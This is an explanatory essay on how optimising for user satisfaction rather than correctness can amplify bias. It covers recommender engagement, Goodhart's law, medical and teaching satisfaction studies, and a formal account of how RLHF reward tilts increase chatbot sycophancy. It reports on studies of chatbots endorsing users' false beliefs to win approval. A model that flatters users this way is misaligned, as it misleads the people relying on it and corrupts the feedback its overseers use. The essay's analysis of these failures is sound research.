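# Feedback loops that amplify bias in systems optimised for user satisfaction rather than correctness

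## How a satisfaction signal can feed back on itself

Companies that run search engines, social media feeds, video sites and chatbots adjust what these systems show people based on how people react. A recommender system (software that selects and orders items for each user of a feed or a shop) learns from clicks and viewing time. Chatbot developers collect thumbs-up ratings and record which of two answers people preferred. A *satisfaction signal* is any measure of user approval that a company uses to tune a system, such as clicks, watch time, ratings, acceptance of a suggestion or return visits.

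*Correctness* means agreement with the facts, or with the best available practice, whether or not the user likes the answer. Users often approve of correct answers. Someone who asks for a train time, for example, wants the right one and will drop an app that gets it wrong. But when users cannot check an answer, or would rather hear a wrong one, a system tuned to approval can learn to give wrong answers. These errors can then alter what people believe and what data the system next learns from, so the next version can start from a worse position than the last. How often this happens, and how strongly, is an open empirical question, and part of the dispute comes from people using the same words for different things.

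### Why companies tune to satisfaction

Companies optimise for satisfaction mostly because it is cheap to measure. A click arrives within seconds, costs almost nothing to log, and exists for every user. To check whether an answer about a drug interaction was correct, a company has to pay a pharmacist, and to check whether financial advice was good, it may have to wait years for the outcome. Most AI technologies work by optimising a set of metrics, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, so a critic who wants a feed to stop maximising engagement still has to say what it should maximise.

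*Engagement* here means observed use, such as clicking, watching or replying. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop that included staff from seven major platforms. Platforms have a commercial incentive to rank this way. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

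Platforms can also ask users directly, for instance whether a post was worth their time. The answers give a *stated preference*, meaning what users say they want or value. But platforms survey only a small fraction of their users, so engineers train a model to predict how the rest would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported that the typical correlation between predicted and real answers was only about 0.2. Item quality scores, which come closer to measuring correctness, may require paid raters.

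Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that researchers too often treat behaviour as if it were preference or value. This is a good point, but even a perfect survey of users' considered preferences would not measure correctness, because a user can sincerely value a wrong answer.

### One question, followed round the loop

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Controlled trials have found no such effect, but many parents think they have seen it at birthday parties. The chatbot agrees that sugar winds children up and recommends cutting down. The answer matches the parent's impression, and the parent presses thumbs-up. When another parent asks, the chatbot explains the trials and suggests that the party itself is the more likely cause. That parent presses thumbs-down.

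The company logs both reactions along with thousands of others, and its next update moves the model towards the kind of answer that users approved of. The next parent who asks is therefore more likely to read that sugar is to blame. Some parents repeat this advice to friends, and some of those friends later ask the chatbot the same question, more confident than before of the answer they expect. Their ratings go into the following update.

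Suppose sugar gets the blame in 30 of every 100 such conversations with the first version, 40 with the second and 47 with the third. Each version has a *bias*, meaning a systematic departure from correctness or, where no single answer is right (as with the choice of news stories), from what an impartial selection would show. Unfairness between groups is only one kind of bias. *Amplification* is the growth of a bias from one stage or round to the next, measured against a stated baseline, here the first version's 30 in 100.

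A *feedback loop* is a process in which a system's outputs change the data or people it later learns from. Rising figures alone do not prove that one exists. A model trained only on a fixed file of old ratings could go from 30 to 40 to 47 if it needed several updates to reach its target. The chatbot's case counts as feedback only if its earlier answers changed the later ratings.

### What a claim of amplification has to show

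A claim that a system amplifies bias through feedback on a satisfaction signal therefore needs four links:

1. The signal favours the error: users approve of the wrong or one-sided answer more often than the correct one.
2. The system optimises the signal.
3. The system's outputs change its users, or the data it later learns from.
4. Because of that change, the bias in the next round is larger.

Optimisation can happen where an outsider would not look for it. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform might "maximise" something: the goals of the whole company, team goals over six to twelve months, tests of a week or two used to decide whether to launch a feature, and the weights inside the ranking formula. So a company that never trains a model on thumbs-up ratings still optimises for satisfaction if it keeps releasing whichever version users liked better in the trial.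 A company can also do both, as OpenAI did with the over-agreeable GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, notes that a single test on a fixed dataset can detect a bias, but only live use or a simulation of repeated rounds can show whether the bias grows. Even then, the growth might have a cause outside the feedback loop. For example, a popular documentary might increase belief in the sugar story, and the chatbot's ratings would rise with it. A fair comparison would involve retraining one copy of the chatbot on reactions to its own latest answers and another on reactions to the original version's answers, with both sets of reactions collected over the same months from separate groups of users.

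Researchers have found evidence for individual links much more often than for a complete loop. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divide the loop in recommender systems into three variables (what users engage with, what the system shows, and what users think) and three causal effects that connect them. There is some evidence for each effect. Automated accounts that watch partisan videos tend to be shown more of them, political advertising and cable news can shift opinions a little, and people often engage more with material that supports their views. But the effects tend to be small or to depend on context, and the studies measure different things, such as the political slant of recommended videos or how people vote, so their results can't simply be combined to show a complete loop.

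A feedback loop can be too weak to notice even when every step in it has a real effect. If each of three steps passes on 30% of the change that reaches it, one trip round the loop returns 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%, of the original change. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani also observe that the platform's algorithm controls only the step from engagement to what the system shows. The other two steps depend on human psychology and on everything else in people's lives.

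### Five kinds of loop

The sugar example combines several mechanisms, since both the parent's opinion and the stock of ratings change. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates such mechanisms by which component the system's decision affects. It checks this scheme against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and arrives at five loops, which can operate at the same time.

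| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in Pagan and colleagues | Counterpart in the sugar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant, so its new data come from native speakers | Parents who want the trial evidence go elsewhere |
| Individual | The person's actual opinions or traits | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion | The parent becomes surer that sugar is to blame |
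| Feature | What the system records about the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | The stored chat history describes a parent who avoids sugar |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan | Ratings exist only for answers the chatbot gave |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default likelier | A confident tone earns a thumbs-up that the claim alone would not |

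For systems tuned to satisfaction, the model, outcome and individual loops matter most. The model loop determines which reactions the system collects. The outcome loop changes the reactions themselves, and is one route to performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts. The individual loop operates through people's beliefs. Sampling loops also deserve some attention, because users who leave stop sending a signal, and a company can easily mistake the remaining users' satisfaction for success.

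### Loops that enlarge, shrink or preserve a bias

Lerman describes feedback loops as processes that amplify small initial differences, but simulations by Pagan and colleagues show more varied effects. The simulated platform had 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, which it recommended to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking exceeded one half. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to the groups' current shares. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 and stayed there. In the individual loop, a recommendation raised a user's interest and the lack of one lowered it, and the two groups drifted to opposite extremes. In the outcome loop, a recommendation itself made a click more likely, so a model that had started without error came, after retraining, to overestimate interest in one group by about 0.2 on a scale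 from 0 to 1 and underestimate it in the other by the same amount.

The feature loop did the reverse. The system began by underestimating one group's interest, and new data on what those users clicked gradually corrected the error. The model loop had a mixed effect. The system soon made accurate predictions for the group it recommended the item to, but took far longer to do so for the group it mostly passed over. These results show that feedback does not always make a bias worse, but they follow from rules the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence of how common each pattern is on real platforms.

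Loops that damp an effect also occur outside simulations. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. If the first forecasts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which brings the death about. The second can prompt follow-up care by forecasting that a patient will probably return to hospital, and that care keeps the patient at home. The chatbot might damp its own error in a similar way if parents cut out sugar on its advice, noticed no difference, and gave the next such answer a thumbs-down.

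A loop can also leave a bias roughly unchanged. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied models whose outputs are added to the human-made data used to train later models. They found that the bias stays stable if a model's outputs reproduce the proportions in its training data. A chatbot that did this would keep blaming sugar in about 30 conversations out of 100, while one that always gave the answer that scored best with users would move towards 100. Tuning for approval therefore works against stability in this kind of loop, because it shifts outputs away from the proportions in the training data.

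Engineers call a feedback loop *positive*, or reinforcing, if it enlarges a disturbance, and *negative*, or balancing, if it shrinks one; "positive" here does not mean good. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask where the system settles, because a reinforcing loop can level off and still leave a large bias, as happened with the dwindling group in their sampling run. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani give practical reasons to expect levelling off on recommendation platforms: people have limited hours to spend, they also listen to friends and family, and some recommenders force a degree of variety. In most cases it is therefore more useful to measure how far the bias rises before it stops, and how many rounds that takes, than to look for runaway growth.

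### Where the idea comes from

The self-fulfilling prophecy, a term from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the oldest of the three ideas behind this subject. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a fictitious solvent bank that was ruined when a rumour of insolvency led depositors to rush to withdraw their money. The false belief had led people to act in ways that made it true, and anyone who had spread the rumour could now point to the collapse as proof. Merton called the result a "reign of error". In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) includes this misreading in the definition, which requires the people involved to take the outcome as evidence that the belief was right from the start. His test for such a prophecy is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome.

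The parallel with satisfaction signals is close but imperfect. The claim that sugar causes hyperactivity stays false however many parents approve of it, but the system's prediction that parents will like hearing it can come true. A company that sees approval rise may then conclude that it has discovered what users wanted all along.

The second idea, Goodhart's law, concerns the signal and its optimisation. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, warned that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

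In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a measure can track the goal well under gentle optimisation and fail under strong optimisation, so there may be no early sign of trouble. All of this can happen without a feedback loop, when a single optimiser pushes hard on a fixed measure.

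Eli Pariser, an internet activist, brought the loop to wide attention in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He feared that personalisation would give each person "a unique universe of information", and he described a "you loop" in which a recommender's picture of a user and the user's behaviour reinforce each other. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani trace this worry back to the 1950s, by way of Nicholas Negroponte's imagined newspaper, the "Daily Me", and note that Cass Sunstein had popularised the related term "echo chamber" in 2001. Some later writers use "filter bubble" for a fall in the variety of what a system recommends, and others for groups of people who choose to talk only among themselves. Many studies of filter bubbles measure only *exposure*, meaning which items a system shows and how prominently, and don't test whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

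## Why satisfied users are not always well served

The chatbot in the sugar example learned a false answer because parents approved of it more than the true one. People can rate a worse answer higher for at least four reasons.

Users may be unable to check an answer. A parent cannot run a controlled trial to test one, so the rating depends on whether the answer sounds right. Users may also have to judge too early, as when someone rates financial advice on reading it but learns only years later whether it was good. People also like to hear that they are right. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that participants rated agreeable chatbot answers as higher quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews evidence that the people who compare answers for AI training also tend to prefer those that match the user's views. Finally, people do things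 on impulse that, on reflection, they would rather not do.

Collecting more ratings does not solve any of these problems. Errors in different directions cancel out in a large sample, but a bias that most raters share remains in the average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about raters who work under stress. Their hypothesis that stress changes what raters reward is still untested, but the point applies to any shared bias.

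### Acting against one's own wishes

A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may refill it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example to introduce a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform goes wrong because it treats what users do as what they want.

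Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the considered self looks ahead and judges whether the visit is worth the time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees items one at a time, and each appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the researchers call the "moreishness" of the content. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking about it. The considered self can decide to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

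An item is worth v on average to the considered self, as long as that self is still interested, and it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, interest continues with probability q. It therefore lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Once it ends, the user stays only while the impulsive self is hooked, which takes up another p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. The net value of a visit, U, and its length in items, T, are then:

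U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A user who expects U to be negative stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and the platform tries out content that is more and more moreish but otherwise no better or worse:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit (T) | Net value to the user (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
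| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe the middle column, where engagement rises by half and then collapses when the user quits, but it cannot observe the last one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when content varies only in moreishness, the content that maximises the length of a visit gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

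Visits would also lengthen if the platform raised q instead, by finding content that held the considered self's interest for longer, and users would then gain. The two cases look the same in data on session length. They often occur together, because content that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. If v in the example rises with moreishness, from 1.5 at p = 0 towards 1.9 at p = 1, the user does best at p = 0.5, with 11 items and a net value of 6. A platform that maximises engagement goes past that point to visits of between 18 and 19 items, which are worth nothing to the user. Engagement can therefore be a good guide to user benefit up to a point, but engagement figures don't show where that point is.

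The model treats items as independent draws from a fixed supply, so it leaves out any adaptation of the platform's content during a visit and any effect of past viewing on the user's tastes. Its standard is also regret rather than error, and someone could regret an evening spent watching accurate documentaries. But impulse may well favour some kinds of error. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than reflective ones and easier to predict, so an algorithm that learns from behaviour will learn mostly from them. This argument is conceptual, though an audit of Twitter's ranking found that users did not prefer the political posts its algorithm chose for them.

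### Patient satisfaction and health

American health plans use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and set part of their pay. Doctors can therefore be rewarded for satisfying patients, just as a chatbot can be rewarded in training for satisfying users. Researchers can compare the doctors' ratings with what happened to their patients.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. The patients rated their care overall from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. After adjusting for income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of care, the researchers found that the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year than the least satisfied quarter,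 and spent 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could trace, for 3.9 years on average, the most satisfied also had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

One possible explanation is that patients ask for tests and drugs they do not need, doctors agree in order to please them, and some of this treatment does harm. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier work that supports parts of this explanation. For instance, doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain, which seldom help. But Fenton and colleagues had no data on whether any treatment in their own study was unnecessary. Another possibility is that sicker people rely on their doctors more, and so like them more. But the excess risk of death grew to 44% when the researchers left out patients with poor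 self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. That makes illness a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out illness that the survey missed. The result is weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, but better evidence that high satisfaction does not show that a patient is getting good care.

Other studies, however, link satisfaction to better outcomes. Boulding and colleagues found that patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days, according to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes work by Tsai and colleagues on major surgery, which found that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher satisfaction ratings, mainly because those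 patients needed less aftercare and were readmitted less often. Critics of Fenton and colleagues also cited studies that linked satisfaction to lower death rates in hospital, according to The PCC's website.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The hospital studies mostly concern things patients can see, such as whether anyone explained what to do after going home, and the effects of a botched discharge appear within days. Surgeons also have fewer chances to earn a good rating by granting a request, since few patients choose their own operation. In a doctor's office, by contrast, a patient may ask for a particular drug and have no way to tell whether it was needed.

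### Antibiotics for a cold

Respiratory infections make a cleaner test, because viruses cause most of them and antibiotics do not work on viruses. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) covers 8,437 visits to 85 doctors on a national telemedicine service. About 66% of the visits ended with an antibiotic. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the visit the highest rating, compared with 72% of those who got no prescription. Among patients who got some other drug, 86% did. Most of the 19-point gap may therefore come from getting any prescription, rather than an antibiotic in particular.

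The pattern also held across individual doctors. Paul Sax, an infectious-disease physician, reports in NEJM Journal Watch's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) that doctors prescribed antibiotics in 19% to 90% of these visits, and that their prescribing rates had a correlation of 0.41 with their satisfaction ratings. No doctor in the lower half for prescribing reached the top quarter for satisfaction. If the service had promoted its best-rated doctors, or trained new ones to imitate them, it would have unintentionally raised the prescribing rate.

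Ashworth and colleagues got a similar result in a much larger comparison of 7,800 general practices, nearly all of those in England. Practices that prescribed antibiotics more often scored higher on every measure of satisfaction with the doctor and the practice, according to Healio's *Antibiotic prescribing influences patient satisfaction* (2015).

This evidence doesn't prove that the prescription caused the rating, because patients who got antibiotics might have been sicker and more grateful for attention. Sax mentions an earlier study that comes closer to a causal test. Doctors gave some patients an antibiotic at once and had others wait or go without. Those who got it at once were more likely to be very satisfied, although they recovered no better.

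The effect is not universal, either. *Antibiotics and respiratory infections*, a study of 113 patients at three family medicine centres, found no link between antibiotics and satisfaction. Patients were more satisfied when they understood their illness and felt the doctor had spent enough time with them. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of outpatients with coughs in several countries, 95% were satisfied, and going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one. The study also suggests that doctors respond to what they think patients want. The odds of a prescription were about 12 times higher when the doctor believed the patient wanted an antibiotic, but doctors were barely better than chance at guessing which patients were satisfied.

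Training doctors can shrink the problem. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that taught its doctors when to withhold antibiotics and how to explain the decision. They prescribed antibiotics in only 14.8% of 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis. Doctors received five stars from 97.7% of patients prescribed an antibiotic, 95.6% of those prescribed another drug and 92.4% of those prescribed nothing. The gap of about 5 points between the first and last groups is much smaller than the 19 points in the study by Martinez and colleagues, but the two services treated different mixes of illness in different years, so training may not explain all of the difference.

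Kambam and colleagues doubt that differences this small matter when nearly everyone is happy. They are probably right about a doctor deciding how to treat a cold, but an automated system ranks its options against each other. If one type of answer reliably gets 5 more good ratings in every 100, a system that maximises ratings will choose it every time, even if users would have been content with the alternative.

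### Good reviews now, worse grades later

Students rate a course before they know how well it has prepared them for the next one. At most universities it is hard to tell whether highly rated professors prepare students better, because students choose their professors and a popular one may attract stronger students. The US Air Force Academy avoids this problem by assigning students to professors at random and requiring everyone to take the follow-on courses.

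*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the academy's records to compare three measures of a teacher: students' grades in that teacher's course, their evaluations of the teacher, and their grades in later courses. Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, puts the sample at over 10,000 students. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course received better evaluations, but their students did worse in more advanced courses. Students of experienced and highly qualified professors in mathematics and science got lower grades at first and higher grades later.

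Orzel describes the negative correlation between a professor's immediate and later effects as small, and a military academy may not be typical. Still, random assignment makes this some of the best causal evidence that students' reviews can fail to reflect how well a professor teaches. A professor who drills students for the exam could produce this pattern, since the students would feel well taught and do well until a later course required them to understand the material. Tuning an AI tutor to students' ratings at the end of each lesson would create the same incentive to drill.

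### What Claude's users approved of

Direct evidence on chatbots comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts. They looked for three risks. A conversation could distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. It could lead users to let Claude make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is "toxic". Or it could lead them to let Claude do things that ought to reflect their own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

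Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Most moderate or severe risks to belief came from sycophancy, in which the model endorsed the user's view even when it was wrong. Outright invention by the model was a much less common cause. Risks of all three kinds were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

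Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of risk and consistent across subject areas.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier often identified the second kind of case by an expression of regret, such as a user saying of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". The difference may also arise because people mark an answer down once they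 discover that it misled them, and users who have adopted a false belief have not discovered this yet.

These data can't show that users prefer being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the warmth or the practical help and hardly noticed the doubtful claim. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, because they never saw one. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The classifier measured a risk of distortion, so many of the conversations it flagged may have done no harm.

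Human approval also does not have to feed directly into training. Human comparisons of answers can instead be used to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, generated 32 answers to each, and measured how often the highest-scoring answer was risky as the reward model chose from larger and larger sets. That share barely changed, so the reward model neither reproduced the tilt in the raw thumbs data nor corrected the problem.

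### Novices who could not tell the difference

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested whether users notice a bad programming assistant, since errors in software are often easy to detect because a program either runs or fails. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each had to repair two faulty models, with 10 to 15 minutes and a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on the student's misconceptions from another model that had the solutions. The only difference was that one chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic.

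With the ordinary chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the faulty model's performance. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought a similar share of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally. But the sycophantic chatbot confirmed their mistaken ideas, and they spent their time trying to make those ideas work. One student stuck in such a loop said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

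The students' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 students did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some who struggled with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. This matters for any company that relies on ratings, because users who blame themselves do not press thumbs-down. One student still wrongly believed that the ordinary chatbot had made a mistake in saying that the model was overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work well on new cases), and gave it a low mark for reliability as a result.

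The study had only 24 participants, individual results varied widely, and the researchers encouraged students to state their theories first, which gives a sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. A sample this small could also have missed a modest difference in ratings. Equal ratings are a milder problem than the one in the sugar example, where users preferred the error. A company that tuned its chatbot to these ratings would have had no reason to make it more or less sycophantic.

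The students thought that their models had improved more with the ordinary chatbot, and that it had given them more alternative ideas. Asking about the result therefore revealed a difference that asking about the chatbot's helpfulness did not.

Coding assistants suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, and whether the programmer accepts a suggestion is a convenient satisfaction signal. It looks more objective than a thumbs-up because it records a decision about real work. But people often accept code after a glance, before running it, so training on acceptance would reward code that looks right. This hardly matters for a misspelt variable name, because the program fails at once. A security flaw, or a mistake that appears only with unusual input, may stay hidden for months, by which time the acceptance is already in the training data. A better signal would be whether the code passed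 its tests or was still in the program weeks later, although that would take longer to collect and would still miss flaws that no test covers.

### When approval is a good guide

Approval is most informative when users can check the answer themselves, which depends on the user as well as the task. A student in the study by Bo and colleagues remarked that wrong information is easy to spot in a field one knows well, but that they could not tell during the experiment. An expert's approval of a piece of code may therefore be good evidence that it is correct even where a novice's is almost no evidence, and a company that pools the two will mostly learn from whichever group is larger.

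How soon an error becomes apparent also matters. A wrong train time comes to light the same day, and a poor discharge plan within days or weeks. When errors take longer to appear, a company can sometimes compensate by asking for feedback later, for instance a year after giving financial advice instead of at the end of the chat, but only if the user will know by then how the advice turned out.

Many complaints point to real faults, such as a broken link, an arithmetic error or an answer to a different question, and a company that ignored them would make its product worse. Others come from people who did not like a correct answer. Antibiotics are never the right treatment for the two conditions that Kambam and colleagues studied, yet 2.4% of patients who got no prescription gave their doctor one star, compared with 0.1% of those who got an antibiotic. A telemedicine company that investigated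 its one-star visits to find bad doctors would mostly have found doctors who had correctly withheld the drug. Someone therefore has to read and check complaints, because their content is much more useful than their number.

The balance between these two kinds of complaint can also shift over time. The share of risky conversations in Anthropic's feedback data grew during 2025, and one explanation Sharma and colleagues consider is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes. Users would then report fewer plain failures, and a larger share of their feedback would concern personal and contested questions, where they are least able to tell a good answer from a pleasing one. If that is right, thumbs-up ratings become a poorer guide to correctness as the chatbot improves.

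## How training on approval increases agreement with mistakes

Users may prefer a wrong answer, but their preference changes a chatbot only if its developer optimises for it. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers people choose. RLHF can make a model more or less accurate, depending largely on the *reward tilt*, which is how much higher the training process scores agreeing with a user's false belief than correcting it.

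### How human feedback changes a model

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate sample answers. It adds three steps:

1. **Comparison.** The model writes two answers to the same question, and a paid rater picks the better one. For the sugar question, one answer might blame sugar and the other explain the trials.
2. **Reward model.** Engineers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model gives each answer a score, r. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers the first answer to the second with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 0.5 means 62%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.
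3. **Policy update.** The chatbot answers a large number of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read them.

The reward model is only an approximation, and a chatbot that chased its scores without limit could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of training as:

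maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the *optimisation pressure*. The model moves further towards high-scoring answers as β increases, and barely moves when β is small because the penalty dominates.

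### Why the change is a covariance

For a question in which the user implies a false belief, let A be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A is then the share of sycophantic answers. In the model that best meets the training goal, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr) and divided by a constant, Z. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

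If E stands for an average over the starting model's answers, the new share of sycophantic answers is E[A × e^(βr)]/Z. Subtracting the old share, E[A], gives:

change in sycophancy = (E[A × e^(βr)] − E[A] × E[e^(βr)])/Z = Cov(A, e^(βr))/Z

The central result of Shapira and colleagues is that the covariance is positive when the agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises if agreement is overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers, and falls if correction is overrepresented among them.

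Under weak pressure e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, which makes the result simpler. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, then:

change in sycophancy ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting answers)

The last term is the reward tilt, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. The other terms cannot be negative, so under weak pressure the tilt alone determines whether training makes the error more or less common.

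### From 30% to 76%

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers blame sugar for hyperactivity, and every such answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. Each increase of 1 in β then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If corrections score 0.5 more instead, each increase divides the odds by about 1.65.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share blaming sugar if agreement scores 0.5 more | Share blaming sugar if correction scores 0.5 more |
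|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

The weak-pressure formula gives 40.5% for the first case at β = 1, against an exact figure of 41.4%. A tilt of 0.5 corresponds to a fairly mild preference, with raters choosing the agreeing answer 62 times out of 100. At β = 10, though, the trained model would produce the answer that blames sugar more than 98% of the time, because training rewards whichever answer scores higher, however small the lead.

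Repeated updates have the same effect as stronger pressure. If a company trains a model in four successive rounds at β = 1, and the tilt stays at 0.5, the share rises from 30% to 41%, 54%, 66% and then 76%. A single round at β = 4 also produces 76%, because the four rounds together multiply the odds by the same factor. This assumes that each round penalises movement away from the latest model. If every round penalised movement away from the original model instead, the share would stay at 41%.

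This growth is not yet a feedback loop, because the chatbot's answers have not changed the raters. In a loop, the tilt would change. If users who had read the earlier answers came to like agreement more, so that the tilt grew from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the share after three rounds would be 78% instead of 66%.

The result also depends on how often the model makes the mistake before training. If only 1% of its answers blame sugar at the start, the same tilt raises that share to just 7% at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. Questions on which the model is already uncertain are most at risk.

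Average scores can mislead when optimisation pressure is strong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement scores higher on average but a few corrections score extremely well. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Starting again from 30%, agreement rises to 33% at β = 0.3 but falls to 12% at β = 1, because the stronger pressure gives much more weight to the few high-scoring corrections. Conversely, agreement can rise despite a lower average score if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. A developer who checks only the averages could therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

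### Where the tilt comes from

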